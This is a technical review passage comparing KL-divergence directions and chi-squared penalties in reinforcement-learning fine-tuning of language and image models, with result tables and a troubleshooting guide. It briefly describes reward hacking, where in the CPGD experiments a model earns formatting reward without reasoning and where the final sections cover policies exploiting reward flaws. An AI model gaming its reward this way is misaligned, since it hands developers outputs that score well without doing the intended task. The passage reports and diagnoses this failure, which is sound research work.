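Training is stable when the reward rises without collapsing and repeated runs end with similar scores. Studies disagree about which direction of KL helps more, partly because they keep the policy close to different policies. Reverse KL scored higher than forward KL in a mathematics test that used the frozen reference model as the target, while most differences in image generation with that target were small. The two directions have almost the same gradient when the target is the policy that generated the current batch, unless an update is large. Several of these comparisons also used formulas that may not match the named penalties.

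### The reference model as the target

GRPO turns rewards into advantages by subtracting the average reward for the prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. FRPO, the method in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, applies the penalty after this step. It reduces each token's advantage by β times the sum of log u over that token and all later ones, so an early token is also penalized for later departures from the reference model.

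The paper's test of KL direction used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on about 12,000 mathematics problems with five responses per prompt and β = 0.01, FRPO's standard setting. Reverse KL did better than forward KL, and the choice between the k1 and k3 estimators mattered most under forward KL. The table gives pass@16 in per cent for the k3 versions. The "centred" runs also subtract an estimate of the average penalty, because k3 is never negative and would otherwise always lower the advantage.

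| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 78.6 | 25.8 | 16.8 | 69.7 | 57.2 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Forward KL | 75.6 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 70.6 | 53.1 | 46.4 | 47.8 |
| Reverse KL | 84.8 | 32.2 | 11.8 | 79.2 | 58.6 | 48.0 | 52.4 |
| Forward KL, centred | 75.2 | 20.7 | 10.5 | 72.7 | 52.5 | 46.9 | 46.4 |
| Reverse KL, centred | 68.3 | 20.6 | 19.9 | 76.4 | 54.1 | 47.8 | 47.9 |

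Reverse KL leads by 4.6 points on average, but centring the penalty lowers its score by 4.6 points and shrinks the lead to 1.5 points. Because the lead depends so much on this implementation detail, it is weak evidence about the divergence itself.

The paper suggests that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics, but it also attributes FRPO's better pass@16 to higher entropy, so the amount of entropy can't be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is that the runs used the wrong formula for forward KL. The version in the main text includes the weights needed for the policy's own samples, while the version in an appendix is correct only for samples from the reference model. If the runs used the appendix version on the policy's samples, the k1 term was −log u, which is the reverse KL penalty with its sign flipped and would have rewarded distance from the reference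 model. The k3 term would have been u − 1 − log u, which hardly penalises small changes and further lowers the probability of tokens that have already become rare. These errors would also explain why the choice of estimator mattered so much under forward KL.

The paper's main experiment compares different placements of the penalty. Each cell gives average single-attempt accuracy, then average pass@16, over the same six test sets.

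| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 30.6 / 49.5 | 42.5 / 59.1 | 49.9 / 64.6 |
| KL in the loss | 30.6 / 50.9 | 48.7 / 68.3 | 45.7 / 61.8 |
| FRPO (reverse KL) | 30.7 / 52.2 | 46.5 / 66.6 | 53.6 / 72.6 |
| KL in the reward | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |

At 1.7 billion parameters, the size used in the direction test, the penalty made no difference to single-attempt accuracy. In the larger models, its effect was large but inconsistent. Putting the penalty in the loss gave the best result at 4 billion parameters but the worst of the three stable methods at 30 billion. If this method used the usual k3 loss, it had a forward KL gradient, so neither direction performed better at both sizes.

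The collapses in the last row come from combining the penalty with GRPO's normalisation. Suppose all five responses to a prompt are correct. Their rewards are equal, so they normally provide no training signal. If β log u is first subtracted from each reward, the responses differ only in their penalties, and dividing by the standard deviation scales those differences to a standard deviation of one, however small β is. The paper argues more generally that this division rescales the penalty along with the reward, so the strength of the penalty varies from prompt to prompt.

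Subtracting the penalty before any rescaling, as Liu and colleagues advise, keeps the ratio of penalty to reward at β, but the penalty can still dominate when the rewards are equal. An implementation can avoid this by not dividing by the standard deviation, or by subtracting the penalty after the division, as FRPO does.

### Image generation

Chiang and colleagues compared reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon on two models that generate images one token at a time. They trained Janus-7B for 1,600 steps and LlamaGen for 900. The reward was HPS-v2.1, a model of human preferences between images. The table shows results on DPG-Bench, one of three sets of test prompts. ImageReward is a second preference model, and VQAScore measures how well the image matches the prompt. LPIPS measures visual differences between images, so a higher value means more variety.

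| Model and penalty | HPS-v2.1 | ImageReward | VQAScore | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus, reverse KL | 0.2737 | 0.815 | 0.886 | 0.475 |
| Janus, forward KL | 0.2748 | 0.833 | 0.885 | 0.476 |
| Janus, Jensen-Shannon | 0.2748 | 0.837 | 0.888 | 0.472 |
| LlamaGen, reverse KL | 0.2209 | −0.822 | 0.620 | 0.559 |
| LlamaGen, forward KL | 0.2099 | −0.946 | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| LlamaGen, Jensen-Shannon | 0.2214 | −0.804 | 0.631 | 0.544 |

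Across both models, three prompt sets and four quality measures, Jensen-Shannon had the best or joint best score in 16 of 24 comparisons. Reverse KL was best in seven and forward KL in one. But for Janus, the three penalties' HPS-v2.1 scores are within half a per cent of one another on every prompt set. The paper reports neither repeated runs nor the penalty coefficient, so differences this small could be due to chance. The clearest result is forward KL's weak performance on LlamaGen, where it had the lowest HPS-v2.1 score on all three prompt sets.

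The constant terms that Chiang and colleagues leave in the penalties are a more plausible cause of their results than the strength of each penalty. At u = 1 these terms are +1 for reverse KL, −1 for forward KL and zero for Jensen-Shannon, so only Jensen-Shannon avoids adding noise to every token before the policy has moved. Chiang and colleagues instead conclude that forward KL is too weak a restraint, reverse KL too strong, and Jensen-Shannon a good compromise. But a weaker restraint should let the training reward rise further, and forward KL lagged behind during the Janus run and finished last on LlamaGen.

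The variety results also don't follow the textbook rule that forward KL covers more modes than reverse KL. By LPIPS, reverse KL gave the most varied images in four of the six combinations of model and prompt set, and forward KL in only one. Jensen-Shannon had the highest entropy in seven of 12 comparisons, but these entropies measure the spread and arrangement of grey levels within an image, so they are a poor measure of how much the images differ from one another.

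### The policy that generated the batch as the target

Many algorithms also limit how far each update moves from π_old, the policy that generated the current batch. Let v be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under π_old. PPO and GRPO usually clip v, which removes the incentive to push it outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. A KL penalty towards π_old can replace or supplement the clipping.

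*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* replaces clipping with a second reverse KL penalty. The total penalty is

β[α KL(π‖π_ref) + (1 − α) KL(π‖π_old)]

With Qwen2-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, this change raised the average score from 9.07 to 9.52 out of 10, as judged by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 88.4% of the time, up from 80.9%. A further experiment switched the second penalty to forward KL, KL(π_old‖π), and kept reverse KL towards the reference model. Over three seeds, forward KL gave steadier reward curves but a lower final reward. The paper's explanation is that forward KL makes the policy match everything π_old does, which prevents drastic updates but also restricts exploration.

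The printed formula casts doubt on this explanation. It subtracts (1/v) log(1/v), times a coefficient, from each token's reward. The average of this term equals the forward KL, but including it in the reward gives only part of the forward KL's gradient. A token that has become 10% more probable gets a bonus of 0.087 times the coefficient, and a token that has become 10% less probable gets a penalty of 0.117 times the coefficient, so for changes of this size the term pushes the policy further from π_old. If the code follows the formula, the experiment did not test a forward KL penalty, and something else must explain the steadier curves.

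The same paper also indirectly compares the two directions as training losses. Its main method, DAR, calculates the optimal policy under the double penalty, π*, and trains on weighted samples to minimise the forward KL, KL(π*‖π). A variant called DAO maximises the penalised reward directly, which is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL, KL(π‖π*). DAR trained stably and reached a higher reward, while DAO's reward collapsed.

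Both methods have the same target, but DAR also caps the weight of each response at 20. Its weights contain the factor exp(A/β), where A is the advantage in standard deviations. At β = 0.05, this factor reaches 20 when A is only 0.15. Unless the policy has moved far from the reference model, DAR therefore gives most above-average responses the same weight and almost no weight to the rest. This is similar to imitating good samples, which could explain DAR's stability without any special property of forward KL.

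### Why the two directions nearly agree for small updates

*CPGD*, which uses forward KL towards π_old for practical reasons, has no run with reverse KL, but it derives a formula for the difference between the two gradients. With samples from π_old, the common gradient formula gives each token a weight of v f′(v). After dropping constants that average zero, this is v − 1 for forward KL and v log v for reverse KL. A positive weight lowers the token's probability and a negative weight raises it. Using the earlier approximation of u log u, the two weights differ by about ½(v − 1)² near v = 1. As a share of the forward KL weight, this is ½(v − 1), or 1% when v = 1.02 and 10% when v = 1.2. The table gives the exact weights, along with those for half chi-squared.

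| v | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Half chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.35 | −0.25 |
| 1.02 | 0.0200 | 0.0202 | 0.0204 |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

If clipping keeps most probability ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, the choice among reverse KL, forward KL and chi-squared penalties has little effect on a single update. It matters for the few tokens with extreme ratios, where forward KL penalizes large drops in probability most heavily and chi-squared penalizes large increases most heavily.

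The near-equality holds for individual tokens but not necessarily for whole responses. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.002, the response has a ratio of about 7.4. The near-equality also holds only while the policy stays close to its target. π_old changes after every batch, so v starts again at 1 each time, but the ratio to the frozen reference model can keep growing throughout training.

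*CPGD* measures the effect of adding a forward KL penalty. Its experiments trained QwenVL2.5, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, on 15,616 mathematics problems with no penalty towards the reference model. GRPO and two similar algorithms, RLOO and REINFORCE++, collapsed partway through. GRPO did not collapse when it was given either a forward KL penalty towards π_old or an extra clip that limited v to 3 for below-average responses. Standard clipping sets no upper limit on v for those responses.

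The penalty had much less effect on final scores. The paper's own algorithm removes the ratio from the reward term, which already makes training more stable. The table gives average scores, scaled so that the starting model scores 1.

| Version of the algorithm | Without the penalty towards π_old | With it |
|---|---|---|
| With clipping | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Without clipping | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Clipping mattered far more. Without it, responses shrank to almost nothing, because the model had learned to get the reward for correct formatting without reasoning. Adding a penalty towards the reference model lowered the full algorithm's score from 1.11 to 1.05. These results support using a penalty towards π_old to protect against extreme updates when the reward term contains v, but they don't show that either direction of KL is better.

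### A filtered copy of the policy as the target

Forward KL most clearly outperformed reverse KL in a study with a very different target. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed that GRPO gradually suppresses rare tokens such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Rewarding entropy did not solve the problem, because it also promoted irrelevant tokens.

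Lp-Reg builds a target from the policy's own next-token probabilities. It removes tokens less than 2% as probable as the most probable token, which it treats as likely noise, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The penalty applies only if the sampled token is among the least probable 1% in the batch, passed the filter, and belongs to a response with a negative advantage.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics for about 1,000 steps, using only fresh samples. Lp-Reg with forward KL averaged 60.2% on five benchmarks, compared with 57.4% for GRPO. Both figures are the best scores reached during training, so they are somewhat optimistic. Replacing forward KL with reverse KL gave clearly worse results. A 32-billion-parameter model trained stably with the forward version for 3,000 steps.

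Huang and colleagues explain that the filtered distribution is only a rough guide. In their view, reverse KL forces the policy to imitate it strictly, while forward KL objects only when the policy discards a plausible token. This explanation would fit a fixed target. In the runs with fresh samples, however, the target is a rescaled copy of the current policy, and forward KL simplifies. If S is the total probability of the tokens that survive the filter, the target gives each of them π/S, so

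KL(target‖π) = −log S

The penalty depends only on how much probability the policy gives to the removed tokens. When a surviving token's probability falls towards zero, its probability under the target falls too, so the penalty doesn't become large. Forward KL may therefore have helped mainly by suppressing noise. Removing the noise filter caused accuracy to collapse and entropy to explode, which fits this interpretation.

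A more basic problem with reverse KL is that KL(π‖target) is infinite whenever the policy gives positive probability to a removed token, because the target gives those tokens zero probability. A program has to avoid this, for example by replacing zero with 10⁻⁸. If the filter has removed one token with a probability of 1%, the reverse KL is then about 0.13 and the forward KL about 0.01, so at equal β the reverse penalty is about 13 times as large. If the program instead leaves removed tokens out of the sum, the penalty becomes S log S, where S is the policy's total probability on the kept tokens. Minimising it lowers S when S is above 0.37, which encourages noise. The comparison gives good reason to use forward KL when the target contains zeros, but it doesn't show how the two directions compare with an ordinary reference model.

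### How little is known about chi-squared

Almost all the evidence on the stability of chi-squared penalties in online training of language models comes from the RLHF runs of Laidlaw and colleagues. Results in those runs varied less between seeds with chi-squared than with KL, but the chi-squared penalty may have been mixed with forward KL. None of the experiments above on mathematics or images includes a chi-squared penalty. χPO tolerates long training, which is encouraging, but it learns from fixed preference pairs, so an unstable policy can't degrade its own training data.

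Research on updates relative to π_old may provide more evidence. The probability ratio v averages 1 over samples from π_old, so its variance is exactly the chi-squared divergence from π_old. A method that penalises the variance of v therefore applies a chi-squared penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* cites one such method, published by Luo and colleagues in 2026. Results for these methods would show how noisy the penalty is in practice, but not how well chi-squared limits distance from the original model over a whole run.

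### Signs of trouble and what to change

The table combines the experimental results with the penalty formulas. The suggested changes are starting points, since few studies have tested them separately.

| Penalty | Sign in the logs | Likely cause | First change to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | Entropy falls quickly and the reward stops rising | The policy no longer samples alternatives | Replay stored correct answers, then try a larger β |
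| Reverse KL in the reward, with GRPO | Training collapses even at a small β | Normalisation magnifies the penalty | Subtract the penalty after normalisation |
| Forward KL | Entropy stays high but accuracy levels off early | The penalty preserves poor responses as well as good ones | Lower β or apply the penalty only to correct answers |
| Forward KL on the policy's samples | 1/u is occasionally enormous | The policy has sampled something it had almost dropped | Use stored reference responses, or cap 1/u |
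| Chi-squared | A few responses supply most of the penalty | Token ratios multiply over long responses | Cap u in the reward or compute the penalty per token |
| Chi-squared | The reward levels off with the largest u near 1 + R_max/β | The penalty has reached its limit on promotion | Check the best-scoring responses for hacks, then lower β |

Entropy is hard to interpret without also looking at accuracy. In the low-probability-token study, adding an entropy bonus to GRPO reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 48.6% to 23.3%. With Lp-Reg, entropy fell, then rose slowly and levelled off while accuracy kept improving. An early fall in entropy is therefore not necessarily a problem, and high entropy can mean that the model is producing more noise.

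A reward plateau can come from the penalty or from the limits of the model and data. A developer can find out which by continuing training from a saved checkpoint with the penalty coefficient β halved. If the reward and a separate measure of quality both rise again, the penalty was too strong. If only the reward rises, the original β was probably preventing reward hacking.

When results differ widely between seeds, the worst run needs a closer look, because an average can hide two different failures. If that run has an unusually high proxy reward but poor outputs, the policy is probably exploiting a flaw in the reward, and a larger β or a chi-squared term may help. If v became extreme just before the run's reward suddenly fell, the updates were too large, and a lower learning rate, tighter clipping or a penalty towards π_old is a better first step than a stronger penalty towards the reference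 model.
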